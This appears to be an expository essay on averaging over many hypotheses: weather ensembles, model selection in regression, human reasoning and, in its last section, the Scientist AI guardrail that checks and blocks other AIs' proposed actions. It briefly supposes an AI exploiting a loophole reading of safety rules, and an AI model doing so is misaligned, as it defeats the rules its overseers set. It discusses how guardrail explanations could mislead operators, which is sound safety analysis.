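The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes forecasts in sets of 51, called ensembles. Each forecast, or member, starts from a slightly different estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Each member is a hypothesis about the weather everywhere over the coming days, with a weight of 1/51. The members share the same physical equations, unlike the models in the epidemic forecast hubs.

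Suppose each of four ensemble members predicts that a storm will drop 40 mm of rain on a different one of four districts and leave the others dry. The average map shows 10 mm everywhere, which no member predicts. For each district, three of the four members predict no rain, so a map of the most probable values is completely dry, even though every member predicts a storm.

The average map is 30 mm too low where the storm hits and 10 mm too high in the other three districts, so its mean squared error is (900 + 3 × 100)/4 = 300. A member that puts the storm in the wrong district is 40 mm too low where the storm hits and 40 mm too high where it doesn't, so its error is (1,600 + 1,600)/4 = 800. Since one member in four is exactly right, the members' average error is 600, twice that of the average map.

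In this tiny example one member beats the average, but on a real map no member is right everywhere. Christiansen (2021), in *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, explains why the average often beats every member. Each map is treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every place on the map, and the real weather is assumed to be one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. In a space with many dimensions, independent deviations from the average are nearly perpendicular and have nearly the same length, σ. The average map, a member and the real weather therefore form a right triangle with the right angle at the average. The real weather is σ from the average and √2σ from the member, so the average's error is about 29% smaller. Because these distances hardly vary, the average can beat all the members at once.

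Christiansen checked the geometry on maps of daily rainfall over land for 66 days in June, each with more than two million grid points. Pairs of days differed by 6.20 mm on average, and single days differed from the average map by 4.34 mm on average. The ratio is 1.43, close to √2 (1.41). Nearby places have similar weather, so climate maps behave as if they had only about 25 to 100 dimensions. For temperature, the distances between days varied by 14% of their mean over all land and by 34% over northern Europe alone. A single member therefore has a better chance of beating the average by luck in a small region.

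Climate researchers see the same pattern when they average different models. *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* notes that the average often has a lower error than all or almost all of the individual models across a range of climate variables, and shows that the mathematics of averaging could explain this. A low error is therefore not evidence that the average map looks like real weather.

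A weather map averaged point by point often doesn't look like any of the forecasts that went into it. *Single Member Selection in Ensemble Forecasting* compares nine forecasts of global rainfall with their average. The heavy rain that the individual forecasts predict in the Pacific disappears from the average, and dry areas such as California get too much rain. Overall, the average has too much moderate rain and too little light or heavy rain.

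Averaging can also hide a storm that every ensemble member predicts. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products*, a page of its guide for forecasters, describes a case where all the members have a deep low with gales, but in different places. Their average is a shallow depression with weak winds. In a five-day forecast from 10 June 2017, the members' lows were deep enough to plot at 990 hPa, while the innermost line on the average map was at 995 hPa. The members' forecasts implied a probability of over 75% for strong winds west of Ireland, which a forecaster could not have inferred from the average map.

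ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting* says that beyond the first few days, the average of the ensemble's forecasts is more accurate than the control forecast, which starts from the best single estimate of the atmosphere. It adds that meteorologists are wary of averages because they aren't physically consistent states of the atmosphere. The average cloud cover may not even fit the average rainfall. ECMWF advises showing the average together with the probabilities of severe weather.

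### AI models that draw separate scenarios

The first successful AI weather models produced blurred maps without averaging any ensemble members. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a later Google DeepMind model, attributes this to training that minimises squared error. If a network must produce a single map and can't predict where the storm will go, forecasting 10 mm everywhere gives the lowest expected squared error.

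Blurring complicates comparisons between AI and physics-based forecasts. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that two leading AI models that make a single forecast scored better than ECMWF's control forecast but worse than its smoother ensemble average. They remark in another comparison that smoother forecasts can lower the squared error, so some of the AI models' lead over the control forecast may come from blurring.

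Newer models produce separate scenarios instead. *GenCast* refines random noise into a possible state of the atmosphere, then uses each state to generate the next. Repeating the whole process with new noise gives another complete scenario. Each step depends on what the model has already drawn, just as updating after each digit avoided the code 111.

Another approach is to change the score used in training. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

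average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|,

where y is what happened, and x and x′ are independent draws from the forecast. The subtracted term rewards draws for differing from each other. The scores for the four-district storm, averaged over the places where it might fall, show the effect. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Squared error of a map | CRPS per district |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm everywhere | 300 | 15 |
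| No rain anywhere | 400 | 10 |
| Separate scenarios, each with one storm | 600 | 7.5 |

The blurred map scores better than the scenarios on squared error but worse on CRPS. But scoring each district separately can't distinguish scenarios with exactly one storm from scenarios in which every district independently has a one-in-four chance of a storm. Both have a CRPS of 7.5, even though the independent version has no storm 32% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

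A weather model trained by scoring each location separately can still produce maps with realistic patterns across locations. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes one such model, Google DeepMind's FGN. A small set of random numbers shapes the whole map, so neighbouring places can't vary independently.

ECMWF trained its own AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, with a version of CRPS that compares two members at a time. It has run the 51-member system operationally since July 2025 and released a second version in May 2026. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble for conditions above the surface, though the physics-based ensemble was better for wind near the ground.

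Even a single scenario involves some averaging, because each grid cell of AIFS ENS is about 30 km wide. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. The members of AIFS ENS and of the physics-based ensemble got the overall pattern right but underestimated the peaks, AIFS ENS more so. Lang and Magnusson suggest that its coarser grid is one reason, since the physics-based ensemble uses cells of about 9 km. Both ensembles still gave early warning that an extreme event was possible.

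### Explaining an ensemble by its clusters

ECMWF has grouped similar ensemble members into clusters since 1992 so that forecasters don't have to study 51 maps before every forecast. *New clustering products* (Ferranti and Corti, 2011) describes the method ECMWF introduced in 2010, which compares the members' large-scale air flow over Europe and the North Atlantic during several days.

The program first reduces each forecast to a few numbers that capture at least 80% of the variation among the forecasts. It then picks some starting points, assigns each forecast to the nearest one, and moves each point to the centre of its group, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It forms up to six groups, or just one if the forecasts are spread out without clear gaps.

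For each cluster, forecasters see the member closest to the centre. That member is a forecast the physical equations produced, whereas the centre is an average and would be blurred. The number of members in the cluster indicates how probable that scenario is.

The forecast of 2 February 2011 had three clusters for five to seven days ahead. All three began with strong westerly winds across the Atlantic.

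| Members | What happens by day seven | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | The westerlies continue | 43% |
| 15 | A low deepens near the Azores and the westerlies weaken | 29% |
| 14 | High pressure extends over the UK | 27% |

The flow doesn't change in the largest cluster, but it does in the other two, which contain 29 of the 51 members, so the probability of a change is 57%. Someone who saw only the representative of the largest cluster would expect the westerlies to last. A change is more likely than not only when both smaller clusters are included. Without the one that has high pressure over the UK, the probability of a change falls to 15/37, or 41%.

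Ferranti and Corti also measured how much information the summary loses. They replaced every ensemble member with the representative of its cluster and scored the resulting forecasts by CRPS for most of 2010. These forecasts did significantly better than equally small sets of randomly chosen members, but worse than the full ensemble. Random sets of up to six members did no better than the single average map, so a set that small has to be chosen well to be useful.

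ECMWF warns forecasters against choosing the member that has matched the observations best so far, because a member's performance in the first 12 hours has little bearing on its accuracy after two days. An expert-weighting algorithm would make much the same choice.

The clusters also depend on which maps are compared. Two members with similar flow high in the atmosphere can predict heavy rain in different towns, so Ferranti and Corti advise users who care about surface conditions to cluster the surface maps instead. ECMWF still uses clusters for forecasts up to ten days ahead, though its *Clustering* guide describes them as a compromise that may lose important information.

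### Rules for coloured grids

In weather models, all the hypotheses use the same physics. A language model can instead write hypotheses that differ in content, as in a proposed safety design called Scientist AI. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried this on Mini-ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually five cells by five. The solver must work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input.

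GPT-4, a language model from 2023, wrote 6 or 20 candidate rules in plain English, such as "Objects duplicated vertically across grid height." Two methods then assigned each rule a weight. The method inspired by Solomonoff multiplies the rule's accuracy on the training grids by a simplicity score that falls linearly from the shortest rule to the longest. The Bayesian method uses only how well the rule fits the training grids.

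In a puzzle where objects move to the centre, for example, two of the rules had similar accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90. The first method gave the shorter rule a weight of 0.265 and the longer one 0.181. The Bayesian weights were 0.198 and 0.242.

Each rule produces a complete grid for the new input. For each cell separately, the system adds up the weights of the rules that predict each colour and picks the colour with the highest total. The figures below are the shares of cells that were correct.

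| Puzzle | Rules | Weights from simplicity and accuracy | Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift in alternating directions | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns shift in alternating directions | 20 | 60% | 64% |

On a grid of 25 cells, 60% and 64% differ by one cell, and 64% and 48% differ by four. Barber and colleagues write that both methods did worse with 20 rules than with 6, but by their own figures the Bayesian method did better with 20. They also conclude that their method is better calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Their method was less confident, giving probabilities of about 0.65 to 0.68 in some cells of the six-rule column puzzle where the Bayesian method gave almost 0.9. But three test grids are too few to establish calibration.

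The results also don't show that the mixture beat every rule in it, because Barber and colleagues don't report each rule's own score on the test grid. The puzzle with 100% accuracy suggests that it might have, since two of its heaviest rules had made errors on the training grids, but one of those rules may still have been completely right on the test grid.

The paper says that no rule captured the transformation perfectly, "necessitating mixtures rather than clear, interpretable rules." We can explain the colour of any one cell by listing the rules that predicted it and their weights. The whole grid may have no such explanation, because the colours of different cells can come from different rules. The grid can also violate a constraint that all the rules satisfy. If three equally weighted rules each put a single red cell in a different place, every cell is more likely to be background than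 red, so the assembled grid has no red cell.

A system could avoid this by adding up the weights of all the rules that produce exactly the same complete grid and choosing the grid with the highest total. Rules that describe the same change in different words would have their weights combined, and at least one rule would produce the chosen grid. This would suit the usual scoring of such puzzles, which counts an answer as correct only if every cell is right. But if every rule is partly wrong, every grid the rules produce may be too, and then only an answer assembled from several rules could be entirely right.

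## One model to stand for the average

A statistician often doesn't know which inputs belong in a regression. Ten possible inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, and each combination is a model with its own forecasts. Averaging over all of them usually predicts well, but a clinic may need a formula short enough to use by hand, so someone has to pick one model to represent the mixture. Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, showed that the model with the highest posterior weight, though the obvious choice, is often not the best one for prediction, and that the best model can have almost no weight.

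### The model closest to the average

Suppose a forecaster who trusts the mixture has to announce a single number m for an outcome y. The expected squared error is

(variance of y under the mixture) + (m − the mixture's average forecast)².

The first term is the same for every m, so the best representative model is the one whose forecasts are closest to the mixture's. We call the second term the extra error.

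Barbieri and Berger's candidate is the median probability model. To find it, we add up the posterior weights of all the models that use a given input, and keep the input if the total is at least one half.

The simplest proof that this works needs two conditions. The inputs must be uncorrelated, both in the data and in future cases, and the estimated coefficient bᵢ of input i must be the same in every model that uses it. Let pᵢ be the total weight of those models. The mixture's coefficient for input i is then pᵢbᵢ, because the other models have a coefficient of zero. A single model has to use either bᵢ or zero. If we scale the inputs to have variance one and write lᵢ = 1 for an input the model uses and lᵢ = 0 for one it doesn't, then

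extra error = Σ bᵢ²(lᵢ − pᵢ)².

Each input has its own term, and the term is smallest if we include the input exactly when pᵢ is at least one half.

Suppose someone is nearly certain that exactly two of three inputs matter, but the data don't show which two. Each input has a coefficient of 1 when it is in the model.

| Inputs used | Weight | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | about 1/3 | 2/3 |
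| 1 and 3 | about 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | about 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | almost 0 | 1/3 |

Each input has a total weight of about 2/3, so the median probability model uses all three, and its extra error is half that of any model with substantial weight. This model comes from a separate vote on each input, just as a separate vote on each digit produced the impossible code 111 for the lock. That code was useless because two correct digits don't open a lock. Squared error, however, falls as a prediction gets closer, so here the same kind of vote finds the best single model.

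The median probability model is also the one with the most weight if some model has more than half the total weight, or if each model's weight is the product of separate probabilities for including or omitting each input. It has to be one of the models under consideration, which it always is if they include every combination of inputs.

Barbieri and Berger prove a second result for nested models, where each model adds one input to the last, such as polynomials of increasing degree. We add up the models' weights, starting with the smallest model, and choose the model at which the total reaches one half. This is the best single model, even if the inputs are correlated, as long as future inputs resemble past ones and the coefficients are least-squares estimates, or those estimates all shrunk by the same factor.

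Without such conditions, the weights alone aren't enough to identify the best model. In one case with two correlated inputs, a model that uses both has zero weight but is closest to the mixture, even though a model with only one input has at least half the weight.

Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, extended the guarantee to many more priors. With uncorrelated inputs, it holds for any prior that treats the coefficients as independent, including the heavy-tailed priors that statisticians often recommend. They add that an input uncorrelated with all the others can be judged on its own, by whether its total weight exceeds one half, even if the other inputs are correlated with each other.

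### What a single model costs

Barbieri and Berger tried the method on Hald's data, a textbook set of 13 observations with four possible inputs. The inputs are highly correlated, so no theorem applies here. All 16 models started with equal weights. The extra error in the table is a total over observations like the 13 in the data.

| Inputs used | Posterior weight | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 27.5% | 8.19 |
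| 1, 2, 4 | 19.1% | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 17.1% | 1.21 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 16.0% | 1.71 |
| 1, 4 | 10.8% | 29.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.0% | 0.47 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4.1% | 20.42 |
| Each of the other nine | 0.4% in total | at least 118 |

The total weights of the four inputs are 95%, 73%, 43% and 55%, so the median probability model uses inputs 1, 2 and 4. It has the smallest extra error of the 16 models, about one forty-fifth of the heaviest model's. Both errors are small compared with the 2,652 of a model that ignores all the inputs, so even the heaviest model captures nearly all of the mixture's improvement over that model.

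These figures assume that the mixture's own probabilities are right. In another test, Barbieri and Berger simulated noisy points from a known curve and fitted polynomials to them, none of which could match the curve exactly. They measured the real error for each combination of three sample sizes and three priors. Summed over all nine, the median probability model's error was about 2% higher than the full average's, and the heaviest model's was about 9% higher. The median models were often much longer than the heaviest ones. With 100 observations and one of the priors, they averaged 43 terms, compared with 23 for the heaviest models.

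The 2018 paper covers about 6,000 combinations of correlations and sample sizes for two inputs. The model with the most weight and the median probability model were the same in 97% of them. The median probability model was the best single model in 92% of the cases designed to resemble data where both inputs matter, and in about 85% of those where one or neither does. When either method missed the best model, it nearly always picked one that was too small.

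The median probability model can fail badly when several inputs are near copies. Suppose there are three copies of an excellent input and each model may use only one. Each copy has a total weight of one third, so the median probability model leaves out all three and predicts poorly, even though every model with appreciable weight uses one of them. Barbieri and colleagues show that, under a common prior, the remedy for exact copies is to judge them together and include one if the models that use at least one copy have more than half the weight.

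Copies can also distort the mixture itself. If all combinations of inputs start with equal weights, ten copies of one input create a 99.9% prior probability that at least one copy is included, whether or not the input is useful.

### Fitting a model to the average

After choosing a model's inputs, we can also adjust its coefficients by projection, which fits a small model to the mixture's forecasts instead of to the data. *Advances in projection predictive inference* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1968. We first build the best predictor available, called the reference model, which can be a mixture. For each small set of inputs, we find the coefficients that bring the small model's forecasts as close as possible to the reference model's, usually measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. We then pick the smallest set that predicts nearly as well as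 the reference model.

In the example with three equally weighted models, the mixture's three coefficients are all 2/3. The median probability model sets them all to 1, because it is fitted on the assumption that all three inputs matter. Projection onto all three inputs gives 2/3 for each and leaves no extra error. Projection onto two inputs leaves an extra error of 4/9, compared with 2/3 for a two-input model fitted to the data. An average of linear forecasts is linear, so one equation with all the inputs can always reproduce the mixture's average forecasts.

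The single model can't reproduce the spread of the mixture's predictions. In the regression example with the wrong noise assumption, the mixture's predictions were much narrower at some points than at others, and projecting the mixture onto an ordinary regression would erase that difference.

*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) found that averaging usually predicts best, and that projection preserves more of this accuracy than the median probability model or the heaviest model. Projection's results also varied less from one data set to another. *Using reference models in variable selection* (2020) reports that replacing the observed outcomes with a reference model's predictions made several selection methods more accurate and stable. Projection was the best method for finding a minimal set of inputs, but a simple extension of it for finding all the relevant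 inputs gave mixed results. When two inputs carry the same information, a minimal set needs only one of them, so a reader who treats the set as an explanation may wrongly conclude that the other has nothing to do with the outcome.

Posterior summarization explicitly treats the small model as a description of the large one. *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models* (2014) reduces a posterior distribution to a sequence of linear formulas with different numbers of inputs, from which a reader can choose. *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization* (2019) adds a measure of uncertainty by finding the best simple approximation to each function that is possible under the posterior, which gives a distribution of approximations. In the three-model example, this would show that the coefficient of input 1 is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability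 1/3, whereas projection gives only the average, 2/3. *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends the approach to densities and clusters.

Like the born-again trees that imitate forests, these summaries describe a predictor's forecasts and need not be hypotheses to which the predictor gives much weight. The formula with three coefficients of 2/3 matches the mixture's average forecasts exactly, yet the person who built the mixture is nearly certain that the formula is false.

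### Occam's window

Another option is to report a short list of models. Occam's window, which David Madigan and Adrian Raftery proposed in 1994, discards every model whose weight is less than a set fraction of the largest weight, often one twentieth, and averages the rest.

For Hald's data the cutoff is 27.5%/20, or about 1.4%. Seven models meet it, and together they hold 99.6% of the weight. We calculate from the published weights and errors that dropping the other nine adds less than 0.003 to the extra error, far below the 0.18 of the best single model. The list is accurate, but a reader has to keep track of seven equations.

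A stricter version also removes any model that has a heavier model nested inside it, on the grounds that the extra inputs aren't justified. This leaves four models, with inputs {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. It removes the model with inputs 1, 2 and 4 because the model with only 1 and 2 is heavier. If we rescale the weights of the four remaining models, the total weights of inputs 1, 2 and 4 are 93%, 54% and 53%, and that of input 3 is 34%. The median probability model of the short list therefore has inputs 1, 2 and 4, even though the stricter rule removed that model. A rule for removing implausible hypotheses can thus remove the best representative, which doesn't need to be plausible itself.

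### How people reason with several hypotheses

A short list of hypotheses helps only if people combine them. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) describes a related experiment that the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross ran in 1994. Participants saw drawings by several children. Three of the five triangles were by Bob, so nearly everyone guessed that a new triangle was his, with about 60% confidence. When they predicted its colour, they relied only on the colours in Bob's drawings, as if they were certain he had drawn it.

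Johnson and colleagues looked for the same habit in causal reasoning. Participants read about a lake that had lost sculpin fish and crayfish. One species of snail could explain both losses alone, or two other species could explain them together. Most participants preferred the simpler explanation. All of them also read whether bacteria spread "usually" or "occasionally" under each explanation, and then estimated how likely bacteria were to spread in this lake. Someone who weighs both explanations should give a higher estimate when the less likely one "usually" leads to bacteria.

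The table shows average estimates, in per cent, for the participants who consistently favoured the same explanation. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes relative to the first column, calculated as the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| What participants did or learned | Bacteria "occasionally" under both | "Usually" under the likelier explanation only | "Usually" under the less likely one only |
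|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one explanation | 50.7 | 71.7 (0.82) | 48.5 (−0.09) |
| Estimated the probability of each | 60.2 | 70.6 (0.40) | 59.3 (−0.04) |
| Learned the probabilities, about 65% and 35% | 66.0 | 71.5 (0.21) | 60.7 (−0.19) |
| Also learned that "usually" meant 80% and "occasionally" 20% | 34.3 | 64.8 (1.39) | 48.0 (0.58) |

In the first three experiments, the less likely explanation made no detectable contribution, even though participants in the second gave it a probability of 34% on average. This can't be because participants were unable to see that it matters, since they did use it once they had all the numbers. The correct estimates in the last row are 20, 59 and 41, so the less likely explanation should have raised the estimate by 21 points, but it raised it by only about 14.

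Johnson (2017), in *Cognition as Sense-Making*, reports the same neglect in two further versions, including one that gave the proportions of affected lakes with each kind of snail. He also cautions that stating 80% and 20% in the successful experiment may have helped simply by making the gap larger than the words alone suggested. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, find the neglect across eight studies and attribute it to the difficulty of simulating several hypothetical worlds. Johnson and Hill, in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*, find it in predictions of asset prices.

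The evidence from categories is more mixed. In *Category-based predictions*, Ross and Murphy found that people used only one category even when the experimenters emphasised that the classification was uncertain. But a group average can hide people who reason differently, and in some of the early experiments people could have reached the same answers by ignoring the categories and noticing which features tend to occur together. In *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, Murphy and Ross introduced a method for classifying individual answers and found that people sometimes use several categories. In the five experiments of *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, Murphy, Chen and Ross (2012) found that most participants relied on the most likely category but a minority consistently combined several.

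The experiment in Aina and Schneider's *Weighting Competing Models* (2026) is the closest match to a listener who hears competing models. Participants guess whether a ball came from bag A or bag B. Two robots propose different ways of filling the bags, and chance decides which proposal is used. After seeing the ball's colour, participants learn the correct probability that it came from bag A under each proposal, so they only have to weight two numbers.

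About a third of the answers gave full weight to the model that best fitted the ball, 12% gave full weight to the other model, and 18% kept the starting weights of one half each, as if the ball's colour carried no information about which robot had filled the bags. Only 8% matched Bayes' rule. Using the best-fitting model was still the most common approach even when a third model gave the correct Bayesian answer.

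In the paper's example, bags A and B each hold six balls. The first robot puts one purple ball in A and three in B, and the second puts five in A and one in B. The rest are orange.

| Ball drawn | Probability of A, first robot | Probability of A, second robot | Best-fitting model's answer | Bayesian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 25% | 83% | 83% | 60% |
| Orange | 62.5% | 17% | 62.5% | 43% |

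Before the draw, each bag has a probability of 50%. Someone who always adopts the best-fitting model becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour appears, which no consistent reasoner could do. When participants saw both colours for the same pair of models, half gave pairs of answers that were inconsistent in this way.

### Choosing what to tell a listener

These experiments suggest that when an explanation names only one hypothesis, adding a caveat will do little to stop listeners from ignoring the alternatives. People who have just said that an alternative has a one-in-three chance go on to ignore it. An explanation with several hypotheses is more likely to work if it gives both the weight and the numerical forecast of each. Weights without numerical forecasts made no difference in the snail experiments, and few people in the bag experiment worked out the right weights from the forecasts.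 These tasks had only two or three hypotheses, so there is little reason to expect people to do better with a list of seven regressions.

If listeners will treat the model they are given as certain, the right choice depends on how they will use it. For making forecasts from Hald's data, the model with inputs 1, 2 and 4, or a projection, would serve them better than the most probable model. But either model would mislead someone who wants to know which inputs matter, since the model with inputs 1, 2 and 4 has a probability of 19% in the mixture and the most probable model has only 27.5%.

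Barbieri and Berger recommend reporting the total weight of each input and of combinations of inputs. The combinations can show how correlated inputs substitute for one another. In Hald's data, models with input 2 but not 4 have 45% of the weight, models with 4 but not 2 have 27%, models with both have 28%, and models with neither have about 0.002%. The statement "the forecast needs input 2 or input 4" is therefore almost certain under the mixture, even though no single model has as much as a third of the weight. Treating such a statement as certain introduces almost no error. The three-model example can be summarized similarly as "two of the three inputs matter", which is shorter than any list of the models.

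## Scientist AI: answers averaged over machine-written theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer kind of AI with a mixture over every theory that a machine might write about the world at its core. Nobody could list all of those theories with their weights, as a statistician can with the 16 regressions for Hald's data. Bengio and colleagues call the system Scientist AI because they want it to explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail, which checks the actions another AI proposes and blocks those that are too likely to cause harm. Anyone whose action it blocks will want to know why, and the theories behind the average may not agree on the reason.

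### Theories first, then answers

The first of the design's two parts is the world model, a neural network that writes theories to explain the observed data. Each theory consists of statements, in ordinary or formal language, linked as causes and effects. The network should produce theories in proportion to their posterior weights. Shorter theories start with more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

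The second part, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y. The correct value is the mixture prediction over all the theories.

The statements are about the world, not about what people are likely to write. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the data, the system observes only that someone wrote it. It has to use the theories to infer whether the sentence is true.

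Computing the average exactly would take far too long. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains is easy, but working back from wet grass to rain means adding up every other possible cause, including snow and sprinklers. So the inference machine is also a neural network, which learns to approximate the average from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but which takes a large network to play well.

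### The reasons for averaging

The main reason for averaging is to avoid overconfidence. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training doesn't favor keeping all of them over settling on one. Suppose there are two such explanations, and only one predicts that an action will cause harm. A network that has settled on the other will miss the danger, whereas the average keeps half of the predicted probability of harm. Similarly, a safety rule in plain English can have several readings, and an AI that commits to one may pick the one with a loophole.

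This is a good argument for keeping several theories, but it doesn't show that averaging is the best way to use them. The 2025 proposal describes two tests for when the guardrail should block an action. One is whether the estimated probability of harm crosses a limit, and the other is whether the action is harmful under any reasonable reading of the safety rules. The tests give different results when the reading under which the action is harmful has little weight.

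Averaging also protects less when every theory is wrong, because the weight can concentrate on a single false theory, as it did with the two biased coins.

### Where answers that no theory gives would come from

A single harm check can't produce a verdict that differs from the verdict under every theory, because the average can exceed the limit only if at least one theory's estimate does.

Comparing several probabilities can produce an answer that no single theory gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail could indicate the safest option. Suppose two equally weighted theories give these probabilities of harm.

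| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| B | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| C | 3% | 3% | 3% |

C is the safest action on average, but A is safest under theory 1 and B is safest under theory 2. Removing either theory changes the choice, so an explanation of why the system recommends C has to mention both.

A plan with several steps could also combine parts of different theories, as the coloured grids did when each cell was decided by a vote among GPT-4's rules. The inference machine can reduce this risk if the question about each step includes the steps already chosen. Updating after each digit avoided the impossible lock code in the same way.

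### What the proposal promises about explanations

Bengio and colleagues say people must understand why the system produces its statements and decisions, and they call this a core safety requirement. They expect the theories to be readable because the prior favours short ones and each is a network of causes, like the theories of human science. A user should be able to question any part of an explanation and get a more detailed justification. The statements in an explanation should also fit together, and the system can measure how well they do by their joint probability.

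They promise less interpretability for the answers themselves. The inference machine's quick answer is often more precise than what a user could work out from the leading theories, but they concede that it "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare it to the judgement of a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but in daily life relies on fast intuitions that the physicist may be unable to put into words.

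Bengio founded a research organisation, LawZero, to develop the design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. On its website, LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". That claim is stronger than the 2025 proposal supports, because an answer in that design is one number from a neural network, and someone would have to work out separately how much each theory contributed.

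### Two harm checks

Suppose the guardrail blocks any action whose average probability of harm is above 5%, and another AI wants to install a software update. *AI Safety* (2026) uses a similar example. It treats Scientist AI as one safeguard alongside independent checks and operational controls.

In the first case, one theory has a weight of 0.08 and gives harm a probability of 0.9, while all the others give zero. The average is 0.08 × 0.9 = 7.2%, so the guardrail blocks the update. Citing that one theory explains the refusal by all three tests, because the theory's own probability of harm is above the 5% limit, it supplies the whole 7.2%, and without it the average would be zero. The explanation is also useful, because evidence that lowered the theory's weight below 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%, would let the update through. But the explanation has to include the weight, because the theory is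 92% likely to be false and listeners tend to treat the one theory they hear as certain.

In the second case, four equally weighted theories each give harm a probability of 6%, but by different routes. The update may corrupt the backups under the first theory, overload a server under the second, expose passwords under the third, or switch off an alarm under the fourth. The average is 6%, so the guardrail blocks the update, as it would under any of the four theories alone. But each route has a probability of only 0.25 × 6% = 1.5% in the mixture.

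Each theory supports the verdict but has a share of only one quarter, and removing any one of them leaves the average at 6%. If the operators hear only about the backups, they may protect them and try again. The first theory then puts the risk at zero, the average falls to 4.5%, and the guardrail allows the update. The risk has fallen by a quarter, but the operators will probably think it has gone, even though the other three theories still put it at 6%. It would have been better to tell them that all four theories put the risk at 6% and that each predicts a different failure.

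### Recovering the breakdown by sampling

These examples assume that we know what each theory contributes. To find out in practice, we could have the world model write 1,000 theories, calculate the probability of harm under each, and average the results. The model writes higher-weight theories more often, so the sample reflects the weights. Any group's share of the predicted harm is the sum of the harm probabilities under its theories divided by the sum for the whole sample.

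In the first harm check, about 80 of the 1,000 theories would give a 0.9 probability of harm, and these would account for the entire total. A smaller sample is less reliable. With 100 theories, there is an 18% chance that five or fewer would give 0.9, which would put the estimate below the 5% limit.

A theory's share of a prediction equals its posterior weight if the prediction comes true, so we may be able to take a shortcut by asking the inference machine for the probability of each possible cause, given that harm has occurred. In the second check, the correct answer is 25% for each route. But Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to reject questions that start from a nearly impossible premise, because the answers can be unstable. The shortcut would then be unavailable for very improbable catastrophes, where an explanation might matter most.

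Approximation errors can leave part of an answer out of the breakdown. Suppose the inference machine answers 6%, but the sampled theories average 4.5%. The shares account for the 4.5%, but no sampled theory accounts for the other 1.5 points, which pushed the action over the limit. Comparing the two numbers is a useful test of the network. If every theory in a large sample gives between 1% and 3%, an answer of 6% is either an error or the result of a theory that the sample missed.

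The test can't show that the world model has missed a theory. The inference machine learns from the world model's examples, so its answer can match the sampled average exactly while both leave out the same danger. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't overlook those.

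The weights can also be wrong, because the system will tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions take a lot of computation. For large molecules, it would therefore give approximate chemical theories more weight than quantum physics. This is sensible for making predictions, but it means a theory's weight depends partly on how easy the theory is to use.

Bengio and colleagues call uncertainty that more computing could remove "computational uncertainty", and recommend a stricter limit when it is large. If the estimate may be off by one percentage point, the guardrail should block everything above 4%. It would then block an action estimated at 4.5% because of the safety margin, so naming any theory as the reason would be misleading.

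### An answer with statements attached

LawZero has since published a non-technical overview, which describes the system as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator", and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design.

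In this version, a network called the Predictor can answer a question directly or with help from a second network, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over sampled combinations of truth values for the statements. The system can return the statements along with the answer.

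Suppose the question is whether an update will cause an outage, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the update disables the backups". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 10%, and an outage a probability of 60% if it is true and 1% if it is false, the answer is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 6.9%.

The case where the backups fail accounts for 0.06/0.069, or 87%, of the answer. A theory's share is calculated the same way, but a single statement is much easier to read than a complete theory of the world.

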